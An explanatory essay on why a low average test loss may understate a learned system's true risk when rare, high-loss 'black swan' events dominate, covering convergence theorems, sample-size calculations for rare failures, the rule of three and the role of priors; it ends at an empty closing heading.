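# Black swans, unobserved risks and the gap between empirical and true risk

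## What are empirical risk, true risk and black swans?

A learned system is a computer program whose rules come from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Its builders test it on a finite sample of cases and give each outcome a loss, a number for how bad it is. The average loss over the sample is the empirical risk. Builders use it to estimate the true risk, which is the expected loss over everything the system will meet in use. Critics of this practice claim that events too rare to appear in the sample, or of a kind nobody has recorded, can make up most of the true risk without adding to the empirical risk. If the critics are right, a low average loss in testing does not by itself show that a system is safe to release into an open environment.

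### Loss and the two risks

Take a spam filter. Each message X has a right answer Y, "spam" or "not spam", and the filter is a function h that gives its own answer, h(X). A loss function L turns the pair into a number. The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The true risk is the expected loss,

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average over all the messages that could arrive, each weighted by its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h) is simply the probability that the filter gets the next message wrong.

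Nobody can compute R(h), because nobody has the probability distribution of future mail. The builders do have n past messages with the right answers attached, and from these they compute the empirical risk,

R_emp(h) = [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)] / n.

A filter that misjudges 200 messages out of 10,000 has an empirical risk of 0.02.

Empirical risk can also guide learning. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) describes empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from a set of candidates, on the expectation that its true risk will be close to the lowest that any candidate could reach. This assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. The paper's example is a neural network for reading the digits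 of American ZIP codes. After learning from 9,709 examples, it misread 5.1 per cent of 2,007 others, compared with about 2.5 per cent for people. That 5.1 per cent is an empirical risk, while the true risk covers every digit the network would ever have to read.

Overfitting is one well-known reason that empirical risk and true risk differ. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a filter that memorises every spam message it has received and discards exact copies. Its empirical risk is zero on the mail it learned from, but it lets through all new spam. Overfitting of this kind is fairly easy to detect, because a test on new messages exposes it at once.

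A fresh test helps much less with rare cases that carry large losses. Suppose the filter makes ordinary mistakes on 2 messages in 100, each with a loss of 1 unit, equivalent to the bother of a stray advertisement. Suppose also that one message in a million is an eviction notice, which the filter always discards, at a loss of 100,000 units. The ordinary mistakes add 0.02 to the true risk, and the eviction notices add a millionth of 100,000, or 0.1. The true risk is therefore 0.12, and five-sixths of it comes from eviction notices. A test on 10,000 fresh messages has about a 1% chance of including one.

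In the other ninety-nine tests, the result is about 0.02, a sixth of the true risk. When a notice appears, that one message adds 10 to the average, and the result is more than eighty times too high. The average over a great many such tests would be 0.12, but no single test of this size gives a result close to that.

The risk depends heavily on the choice of loss. Under the 0-or-1 loss, an error on an eviction notice counts no more than an error on an advertisement, the true risk is 0.020001, and the test result is excellent. As part of a wider critique of empirical risk minimization, Varshney (2016) argues in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that the usual loss functions measure the discrepancy between two answers and do not account for human harm.

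### From the bird to the event

For about 1,500 years, Europeans used the black swan as a symbol of the impossible. The Roman satirist Juvenal compared a good wife to one. In 1636, according to The Conversation's *A rare bird*, the Dutch mariner Antonie Caen noted black birds "as large as swans" off the west coast of Australia, and in 1697 Willem de Vlamingh's expedition found many of them on the river at present-day Perth. In 1843, according to Australian Geographic's *Black swan*, John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" to show how a long run of consistent observations can lead to a wrong generalisation (the problem of induction), and a century later Karl Popper used the swans to argue that observation can refute a general law but never prove it.

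The current sense of the term comes from *The Black Swan*, a 2007 book by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader. Its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, sets three conditions: the event lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility"; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb distinguishes his question, how much of what matters in the world comes from exceptions, from the philosophers' question of whether an exception could exist. A black swan can also be beneficial, such as the spread of the internet, though anyone deciding whether to release a system will care mostly about the harmful sort.

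Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, observe that the conditions about impact and after-the-fact explanation can be checked only once the event has happened. Only the condition about expectation concerns what people believed beforehand. Nobody can therefore list the black swans to come, since an event on the list would no longer be unexpected. For testing, it is better to define a black swan more briefly, as an event of great consequence that past data and current models gave no reason to expect.

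Whether there was reason to expect an event depends on the observer, so Taleb insists that there is no objective black swan. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Similarly, the bird itself was no surprise to Aboriginal people. It was a totem for many of them, and the Noongar of Western Australia told a story of how an eagle tore out the swan's white feathers.

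Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, try to remove this subjectivity by tying the term to common wisdom. They define a black swan as an event that shows the prevailing model of the world to be fundamentally wrong, even if someone had thought of the event. It is unclear how much this settles, since they count the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, while they report that Taleb called it a white one, meaning an event certain to happen eventually.

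*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to a given body of knowledge. One type is an event that other people already know about. This definition suits learned systems because their body of knowledge is unusually easy to identify. It consists of the training sample and whatever the builders put in by hand. For example, eviction notices may be missing from the training mail even though a housing lawyer handles them every day, and the easiest remedy is then to ask a housing lawyer.

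### Four cases under one name

People use "black swan" loosely for at least four different situations, and statistics alone can deal with only one of them, the rare event of known probability. For example, an American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, one of them marked 00, so the chance that a fair wheel lands on 00 five times in a row is one in 38⁵, or about one in 79 million. We can calculate this from the wheel's construction, whether or not it has ever happened in a casino. Barth and Schreft do not call such events black swans, because people already understand the likelihood of an event in the tail of a well-understood distribution.

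The risk of a known kind of event is harder to estimate when nobody has yet recorded one. Black swans were in this position for Europeans before 1636. Juvenal could describe one, but no sighting had been recorded. Faulkner and colleagues therefore class the black swan as something people had imagined but wrongly judged impossible, which they separate from things people never imagined. They again illustrate the difference with roulette, where one gambler knows about the 00 pocket but believes the wheel is a European one, which lacks it, and another has never heard of 00. A long run of independent observations without an event limits how probable it can be, provided that the observations come from the same distribution as future cases. Swans counted in Europe did not meet this condition, so no number of them could limit the possible share of black swans in Australia. The absence of an event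 also doesn't show how severe its consequences would be.

Another kind of event is one that nobody has conceived of, so examples can only come from the past. A planner who listed the dangers of war in 1850 could not have included the atomic bomb, because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity or the atomic nucleus. Barth and Schreft count the bomb's use in the Second World War among their black swans, although its makers had conceived of it by then. Given i.i.d. data, we can use statistics to learn something about the total probability of all the kinds of case not yet in a sample, but not to identify those kinds or estimate the losses they would cause.

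The last case is a familiar kind of event at an unprecedented size. In 2007 financial firms were trading credit default swaps, in effect insurance, on securities backed by American mortgages. Local slumps in house prices had happened before, but Barth and Schreft write that the sellers of these contracts assumed prices could not fall in many states at once. The insurer AIG sold a huge quantity of them on that assumption, which was wrong, and the contracts turned out to be priced far too low. Estimating the probability of large falls from data on small ones requires a further assumption about how quickly the probability shrinks as the size grows.

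Whether an event can be larger than any on record depends a good deal on the mechanism behind it. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, but fire spreads from tree to tree, so a guess about the size of the next fire may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

These cases reflect an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. In 1921, Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can determine numerical probabilities and "uncertainty" for situations where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937, counting the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, but not roulette. Varshney applies the distinction to engineering. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the distribution of outcomes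 is known, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including ignorance of the distribution itself. Varshney argues that safety requires reducing both.

The term "true risk" is awkward in light of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. R(h) is a definite number, but it is an expectation over a distribution that nobody knows, and Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is unknown.

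Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Someone without frequency data can still have degrees of belief and calculate an expected loss from them. This seems a fair reply for house prices or eviction notices, but it is much weaker for the atomic bomb in 1850, because a degree of belief has to be about something. Faulkner and colleagues point out that people never judge the probability of possibilities they haven't imagined. One could reserve some belief for "something else", but it is hard to see what loss to assign to it.

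Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness in the phenomenon itself (from the Latin *alea*, dice). Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, and notes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had been aleatoric would become epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the distinction, as the field uses it, is contradictory.

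Whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly distinguished from aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more data removes, and Kendall and Gal's much-cited 2017 definition describes it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a very small example that this cannot be right in general. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label in region 1 and has no effect in region 0. The uncertainty about the label in region 1 is epistemic, because the label is not random once the bit is known. No number of observations from region 0 can shift the odds for that label from exactly even, although one observation from region 1 would settle it.

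That example is extreme, since the sample never reaches region 1. Young also works out the case where a small share η of the sample comes from region 1 and the labels there are somewhat noisy. The uncertainty then shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, as the usual definition requires, but at least a quarter of it remains while the sample size times η is at most one half. If one case in a million comes from region 1, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after half a million cases.

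## When does empirical risk converge to true risk?

More data usually brings the empirical risk closer to the true risk, and mathematicians know the conditions that guarantee convergence. But estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe can require more data than any test could supply.

### The law of large numbers

Take a filter that its builders have finished and will not change, and write L₁, L₂, … for its losses on successive messages. If the messages are i.i.d. and the expected size of the loss is finite, then with probability 1

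(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n → E[L] as n → ∞.

This is the law of large numbers, with the empirical risk on the left-hand side and the true risk on the right. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that the theory makes no assumption about the form of the distribution. The builders don't need to know what sort of mail people will send next year, as long as their sample comes from the same source as that mail.

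The law concerns a limit, so it doesn't tell anyone how many messages to test. For that we need a second result, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If every loss lies between 0 and some maximum B, then for any margin of error ε

P(|R_emp(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²).

With the 0-or-1 loss, B is 1. A test on 10,000 messages then has less than one chance in a thousand of giving an error rate more than two percentage points away from the true one. We can also solve the inequality for n. To be within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

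n ≥ (B²/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests, since δ appears only inside the logarithm. But the number of tests grows with the square of the maximum loss, so a system that can do ten times as much damage in a single case needs a hundred times as many tests for the same margin of error.

### Choosing among many models

Both results apply to a function that somebody fixed before looking at the data. In learning, however, the builders use the data to pick the function. Suppose they test 1,000 filters on ten messages each, and every filter guesses at random. On average, about one filter will get all ten right. If the builders keep it, they will report an empirical risk of zero for a filter that is wrong half the time.

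A model that memorises its data, like the spam filter described earlier, is a more extreme case. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the inputs are points between 0 and 1, labelled −1 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. The classifier memorises the labels of its training points and outputs 1 for every other point. Its empirical risk is zero and its true risk is one half, however large the training sample is.

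What learning requires is uniform convergence, meaning that the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every candidate function at once. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a "wysiwyg" guarantee, after "what you see is what you get". For a finite list of m candidates it follows from Hoeffding's inequality by adding up the m probabilities of a bad estimate, which gives

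P(some candidate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2m exp(−2nε²/B²).

Choosing among many models requires surprisingly little extra data. With the 0-or-1 loss, about 18,000 cases are enough to put one model's measured error rate within one percentage point of its true rate with 95% confidence. About 88,000 are enough to do this for all of a million models at once.

Most real classes of model contain infinitely many functions, so m is infinite and this bound is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got round this by noticing that n points admit at most 2ⁿ assignments of two labels, so even an infinite class can label a given sample in only finitely many ways. If the number of assignments that the class can produce grows slowly enough with n, the exponential term in the bound shrinks faster than that number grows, and convergence is uniform. They also proved that uniform convergence is necessary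 and sufficient for empirical risk minimization to approach the best true risk in the class. Convergence is not uniform for the class of all possible functions, which includes the one that memorises its training points.

A fresh test set avoids most of this because the model is fixed before it is tested, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies again, unless the builders then use the test results to choose among models. From here on, the argument is about a single finished model and fresh data.

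### What the theorems assume

Anyone who wants to read a low empirical risk as evidence of safety is relying on four conditions:

- The cases are i.i.d. and come from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this is a safe assumption for handwritten digits from many different people. They think it badly wrong in drug discovery, where testing a chemical compound is expensive and chemists choose by hand which ones to test.
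- The expected loss is finite.
- Every loss is below a known maximum B. Hoeffding's inequality needs this, but the law of large numbers does not.
- The loss measures the harm that people actually care about. The theorems are equally true of a loss function that measures something irrelevant, so this is a condition on the builders' conclusion and not on the mathematics.

### One catastrophe in a million decisions

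The test can mislead even when all four conditions hold. Suppose a system's ordinary mistakes cause an average loss of 0.01 per decision. Each decision also has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of one million. Catastrophes then add 1 to the expected loss per decision, so the true risk is 1.01, and ordinary mistakes account for less than 1% of it.

The builders test the system on 100,000 decisions. The chance that they see no catastrophe is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%, and the empirical risk is then 0.01, roughly a hundredth of the true risk. The chance that they see exactly one is about 9%, which makes the empirical risk 10.01, about ten times too high. In the remaining tests, about 0.5%, they see two or more, and the empirical risk is at least 20.01.

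As with the eviction notices, the average over many such tests would equal the true risk, here 0.01 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.01. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. This property is little help to builders who will run only one test, because a single test cannot produce any number between 0.01 and 10.01, so it cannot give the true risk.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) looks at a structure with a failure probability of about 15 in a million. Of 30 independent runs of 8,000 samples each, 27 contained no failures and so gave an estimated failure probability of zero.

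For the catastrophe example, the chance of a good estimate depends on the number of decisions as follows.

| Decisions tested | Expected catastrophes | Chance of seeing none | Chance of an estimate within 10% of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 36% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 0% | 71% |
| 400 million | 400 | almost 0% | 96% |

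Going from one million decisions to ten million doesn't improve the chance of a good estimate. With a million decisions, there is a 37% chance of exactly one catastrophe, which gives exactly the right answer. But the builders couldn't know they had been lucky, since zero or two catastrophes are also quite likely. Ten million decisions do at least almost rule out the worst mistake, which is to see no catastrophes and estimate the risk as zero.

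The figure of 400 million comes from a standard formula. If an event has probability p, its observed frequency in n trials has a relative error (standard deviation divided by p) of √((1 − p)/(np)). Estimating p to within 10% with 95% confidence requires 1.96 times this error to be at most 0.1. When p is one in a million, that takes about 384 million trials. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (Ghazal, Ben Rached and Al-Naffouri, 2025) does the same calculation for radio links and finds that estimating an outage probability of one in a billion to within 5%, again with 95% confidence, takes 1.54 trillion samples.

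Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the formula to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 billion runs. This is fewer than the radio engineers' figure only because the margin is twice as wide and represents one standard deviation instead of 95% confidence. They consider such small probabilities because more than a billion people may one day run agents at the same time, and even a one-in-a-billion failure would then happen often.

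When p is small, the formula depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of catastrophes. Reaching 10% accuracy takes about 400 catastrophes, however rare they are. That is feasible in a simulator, but a real-world procedure that has to cause 400 catastrophes to measure their frequency is no use as a safety test.

With B at one million and a margin of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 180 trillion decisions, nearly half a million times as many as the standard formula. It requires so many because it uses only the range of the loss, so it has to hold for the worst distribution with that range. In that distribution, half of all decisions are catastrophes and the variance of the loss is 250,000 times what it is in the example. For the original test of 100,000 decisions, the inequality gives an upper bound of about 2 on the probability of an error larger than 0.1, which is uninformative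 because no probability exceeds 1.

A bound that uses the variance needs fewer decisions. Chebyshev's inequality, which Ghazal and colleagues mention as a fallback for estimates that don't follow a normal distribution, would require about two billion. But it requires the true variance, which the builders have to estimate from the same sample. If they see no catastrophe and every ordinary decision has a loss of 0.01, their estimated variance is zero, so the standard error bar around 0.01 has no width.

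Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the use of this error bar in tests of language models. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the usual interval has zero width, "incorrectly suggesting certainty". They recommend other intervals for small tests and accept the usual one for tests with thousands of questions. That advice seems reasonable for success rates spread between 0 and 1, as in their simulations, but it is not safe for rare failures. In the catastrophe example, which has 100,000 cases, the usual interval misses the true risk by a factor of a hundred in nine tests out of ten.

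### The safety case against average loss

Varshney (2016) seems to have been the first to state these worries about machine learning clearly, and reports knowing of no earlier analysis of the field based on a precise, decision-theoretic definition of safety. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) repeats the argument and adds cases from surgical robots, self-driving cars and personnel management. The argument combines four complaints about empirical risk minimization, only some of which are about convergence.

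One complaint is that the data may not match the conditions of use. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe surgical robots that learn from skilled surgeons making elementary stitches, which may not represent the variety of a real operation. They also built a model to predict which IBM employees would resign. In the model's results, people from certain acquired companies tended to stay, but this was because their contracts obliged them to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern would not continue. Statisticians can correct a mismatch when they know its form, but Varshney worries about cases where nobody can find out which distribution the data came from.

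A sample from the right distribution can also lack cases of some kinds. For those cases, the model's predictions depend entirely on its inductive bias, the learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. The IBM data might include a single employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. Two models that fit the rest of the data equally well could give opposite predictions about that person. Varshney and Alemzadeh's solution was to have a human look at such cases.

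Regions without data do not by themselves make the empirical risk misleading. They are empty because they have little probability, and under the 0-or-1 loss a region with a probability of one in a million can add at most a millionth to the true risk. Such a region matters to the average only if the losses in it are very large. The complaint about empty regions therefore depends on another complaint, that the usual losses are too abstract.

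Varshney points out that the harm an error does to people can depend on the input X as well as on the predicted and correct answers, and that it may be serious for some inputs and trivial for others. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a spam filter that blocks an important email. They agree that some emails matter more than others, but they do not count losing one as a safety issue, because any harm would be delayed and hypothetical. Yet missing an eviction notice could seriously harm the recipient. If the builders leave such harms out of the loss function, testing will not reveal them, however large the sample.

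The remaining objection is that a model may be used on only a few cases. A hospital that applies a model to a handful of patients experiences the average loss over those patients, not the expected loss. Varshney warns that this average may be much larger than the true risk, though in the catastrophe example it is usually much smaller. A system that makes only 100 decisions in its lifetime has a 99.99% chance of an average loss of 0.01, and otherwise its average loss is at least 10,000. Either way, the true risk of 1.01 is a poor description of what will happen to its users. This is a fair point about expected values, but it has no bearing on whether the empirical risk converges, because it would apply even if the hospital knew the true risk exactly. A regulator responsible for thousands of hospitals would still have good reason to want to know the true risk.

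Varshney divides applications into two types. Medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing have serious consequences, doubtful data and few cases, while choosing the top story for a news site has mild consequences and billions of cases. AI agents do not fit this division because they can combine large scale with serious consequences, so having a lot of data does not ensure that ordinary risk minimization will work well. Yang and colleagues are concerned about a system with perhaps a billion users, where any single run might delete a company's database. Large scale supplies more data, but it also gives a rare failure more chances to happen. Later researchers have treated this problem as central. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), for example, opens its discussion of robustness with black swans and tail risks.

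### Does the share of a rare event vanish?

The argument requires that rare events can make up a large part of the true risk. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, prove a theorem that seems to rule this out. They ask whether a learned controller would prepare the radio part of a mobile phone network for disasters. According to the theorem, the contribution of an event D to the true risk goes to zero linearly as its probability ε goes to zero. They conclude that, "regardless of the choice of L", a system designed to minimise expected loss will make no special preparation for extremely rare events.

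If this were always true, a rare enough event would hardly affect the true risk, no matter how terrible it was. Leaving it out would make the empirical risk only slightly less accurate.

The proof in their appendix supports something narrower. It starts from one loss function and one event D, and holds both fixed. It then constructs a series of new probability distributions in which D has smaller and smaller probabilities ε₁, ε₂, and so on. Each new distribution multiplies the old probabilities inside D by one constant and those outside D by another, and changes nothing else. The contribution of D under the k-th distribution is therefore

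εₖ × (average loss when D occurs),

and the average loss in brackets is the same every time. The product has to shrink in proportion to εₖ, because the other factor never moves.

In the catastrophe example, this means keeping the loss at one million while the probability falls. The catastrophe makes up 99% of the true risk at a probability of one in a million, half at one in 100 million, and about 1% at one in 10 billion. If the loss instead grows in inverse proportion to the probability, so that a one-in-a-billion catastrophe has a loss of one billion, its contribution stays at 1 and its share stays at 99%. If the loss grows any faster, the contribution increases without limit. "Regardless of the choice of L" is therefore correct for any loss function fixed at the start, but not for losses that depend on how rare the event is.

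The theorem's sequence and one in which the loss changes are both artificial, since a real event has one probability and one loss. Its contribution to the risk is their product. The limit doesn't establish how small the probability has to be before we can ignore the event, and one in 100 million is not small enough when the loss is one million.

It is more practical to compare different events that threaten the same system, and the rarer ones are often worse, as with forest fires. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^−1.5 for every x above 1. The mean is finite, and the loss function never changes. The worst one-millionth of cases still accounts for 1% of the total risk, which is 10,000 times its share of the cases. A group of worst cases a thousand times rarer still accounts for 0.1%. Because the mean is finite, the contribution does eventually vanish, but far more slowly than the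 probability does. The theorem's linear rate comes from holding D fixed, whereas this example moves further into the tail.

A fixed loss may be quite realistic for a phone network. If the loss measures quality of service, the worst possible outcome is that nobody can connect, and that is no worse during an earthquake than on any other night. A controller trained on this loss would neglect earthquakes, as Matthiesen and colleagues predict. But they also mention that losing communications at a critical moment in disaster relief could endanger lives, and a loss that counts dropped connections leaves those lives out. So their result is better evidence for Varshney's complaint about abstract losses than for the idea that rare events contribute little to the risk.

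### The objection that a theorem cannot fail

A statistician may object that the law of large numbers is a theorem, so no event, however surprising, can refute it. On this view, critics who say the law fails for black swans have misunderstood it.

The objection is correct about the theorem. It also has considerable practical support, because ordinary testing works very well for systems with small, bounded losses, and Varshney grants that risk minimization has been successful. But the theorem's conclusion depends on its premises, and builders need that conclusion. They can fail to get it because a premise is false, or because the premises are true but the sample is too small. Critics often describe these failures in the same words, though the results are quite different.

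| What is wrong | What the empirical risk does as the sample grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No premise is false, but a rare, large loss dominates the true risk | Approaches the true risk, after hundreds of millions of cases in the catastrophe example | Too slow |
| The loss has a finite mean but no known maximum | Approaches the true risk, but no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every such loss | Too slow, at an unknown speed |
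| The cases are not independent | May still approach the true risk, but at no speed that holds for all such data | Too slow, at an unknown speed |
| The data come from a different distribution than the cases in use | Approaches the risk under the distribution of the data | Wrong limit |
| The builders choose a model from an unrestricted class and judge it on the same data | Can stay at zero while the true risk is one half | Wrong limit |
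| The loss does not measure the real harm | Approaches the expected value of something else | Wrong limit |
| The expected loss is infinite | Grows without bound | No finite limit |
| The distribution keeps changing | May never settle, and has no single true risk to approach | No limit |

The entry on losses without a known maximum reflects a theorem that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956. The entry on dependent cases follows *Learning from dependent observations* (2007), which shows that dependent data can obey a law of large numbers without having a uniform rate of convergence. Dependence can also make the average approach the wrong number. This happens when every case in the sample comes from one unusually calm year, because the cases share a circumstance that later years may not.

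Collecting more data of the same kind helps only when empirical risk converges to the true risk too slowly. If it converges to the wrong value, more data just makes the wrong estimate more precise. Suppose the catastrophe in the example happens only on icy roads, and the builders test their system only in summer. After 400 million decisions, they will report a risk of 0.01 with hardly any statistical error, but the true risk will still be 1.01.

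The builders also can't tell from the test result which of these situations they are in. They would see an average loss of 0.01 over 100,000 decisions, with no catastrophe, if catastrophes were impossible. They would probably see the same result if catastrophes happened once in a million decisions, and certainly if catastrophes happened only on ice.

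## What does a record without failures prove?

A test of 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe shows that catastrophes are not common, but not that they are impossible. If one decision in a thousand ended in catastrophe, the builders would have expected to see about a hundred. How much more they can conclude depends on the number of trials and on what they had reason to believe beforehand.

### The rule of three

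Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. We can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made it well known in medicine. The approximation is very good. For 13,000 trials without a failure, *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the exact numerator as 2.9954.

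In the catastrophe example, 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the probability of one, which is thirty times the true probability. If each catastrophe causes a loss of one million, catastrophes could add anything from 0 to 30 to the risk per decision. This range is wide, but it contains the true value of 1, unlike the usual formula's zero-width error bar.

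The 95% means that a system with a p above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that p is below 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) takes up an example from the 1983 paper that shows how little a clean record can prove. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. An agent as dangerous as the old one would have a 78% chance of producing the same clean record.

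The rule also assumes that nobody selected the record because it had no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember 3/n whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Suppose 100 surgeons each perform 50 operations with a true complication rate of 2%. About 36 will have no complications. Someone who hears only from those 36 and pools their 1,800 operations will calculate an upper bound of 0.17%, a twelfth of the true rate.

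Combining several bounds causes the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule, already pessimistic, becomes more so when people combine probabilities. If a machine has ten parts and each has passed n tests of its own, adding up the ten bounds of 3/n gives 30/n for the chance that some part fails. But if the ten failure probabilities added up to more than 3/n, the chance of ten clean records would be below 5%, so the right bound for the whole machine is still about 3/n.

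### The next n trials

Someone about to release a system usually wants a forecast: how likely is a failure from now on? Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to answer this in the eighteenth century. It requires a prior, meaning a distribution that expresses how probable each value of p seemed before the trials. Laplace's prior is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n clean trials is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values:

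∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials will also have no failures is the ratio of two such averages, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the next trial fails is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

If the next run is as long as the clean record (m = n), the chance that it is also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), just over one half. So however long the clean record is, the chance of at least one failure in the next period of the same length is about even. Deployment usually lasts much longer than testing. If the system makes ten times as many decisions in deployment as in the test, the chance of at least one failure is about 91%.

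In the catastrophe example, after 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 50% chance of one in the next 100,000, but the true chance is about 10%. The error comes from the uniform prior, under which half of all systems fail more often than they work. Laplace knew that the rule could leave out relevant knowledge. When he applied it to the sunrise, he added that anyone who understood the movements of the planets should be far more confident than the rule implies.

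### How much depends on the prior

Two reasonable people with different priors will soon agree if the data contain plenty of failures, but they may not if there are none. Winkler and colleagues show this with several priors that statisticians call noninformative because they are supposed to have little effect on the answer. For the contrast agent, the 95% bound ranges from 1.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks.

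They recommend using real knowledge instead. Before seeing the report, a doctor might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and be 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, five times the old rate. They fit a prior to those two judgements, and the upper bound falls to 0.11%. The table compares this with three noninformative priors. (A beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The smaller its two parameters, the more of its probability is near the two ends.)

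| Prior | 95% bound on the reaction rate after 167 clean cases | Chance of a reaction in the next 167 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8% | 50% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default | 1.1% | 29% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.002% | 0.7% |
| Fitted to the doctor's two judgements | 0.11% | 2.6% |

All four rows use the same data. The last row hides a strong assumption, although it looks the most sensible. Its fitted curve is a beta distribution with parameters 0.042 and 27.96, which puts about two-thirds of its probability on reaction rates below one in a million. The doctor never said that such low rates were likely. That probability comes from the choice of a beta distribution, and it is much of the reason the bound is lower.

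Winkler and colleagues also object to choosing a high value of p for the sake of caution. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The screening programme had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives only a 1.7% chance that the baby has the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on expert advice gives 5.3%. A high estimate of the failure rate is cautious in a release decision, but a high estimate of a monitor's false-positive rate would be dangerous, because it makes it easier to dismiss a real alarm when the monitor goes off for the first time.

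Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require assessors to specify a whole prior distribution. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "there is a 90% chance that this software has no fault of the relevant kind". They then consider every prior that agrees with this statement and report the most pessimistic result.

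Suppose the assessors give a probability θ that the software is free of faults, and say nothing about p, the chance of failure per trial, if it isn't. After n clean trials, the chance of a failure in the next n is highest if faulty software has a p slightly below 1/n. With a much larger p, it would probably have failed already, and with a much smaller one, it will probably get through the next n trials as well. If θ is one half, the chance of failure is at most 17%. If θ is 90%, it is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. These limits hold whatever the assessors might have believed about p in faulty software. They depend heavily on θ, though, and no run of clean trials can show whether the assessors' initial choice of θ was justified.

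### Software that must almost never fail

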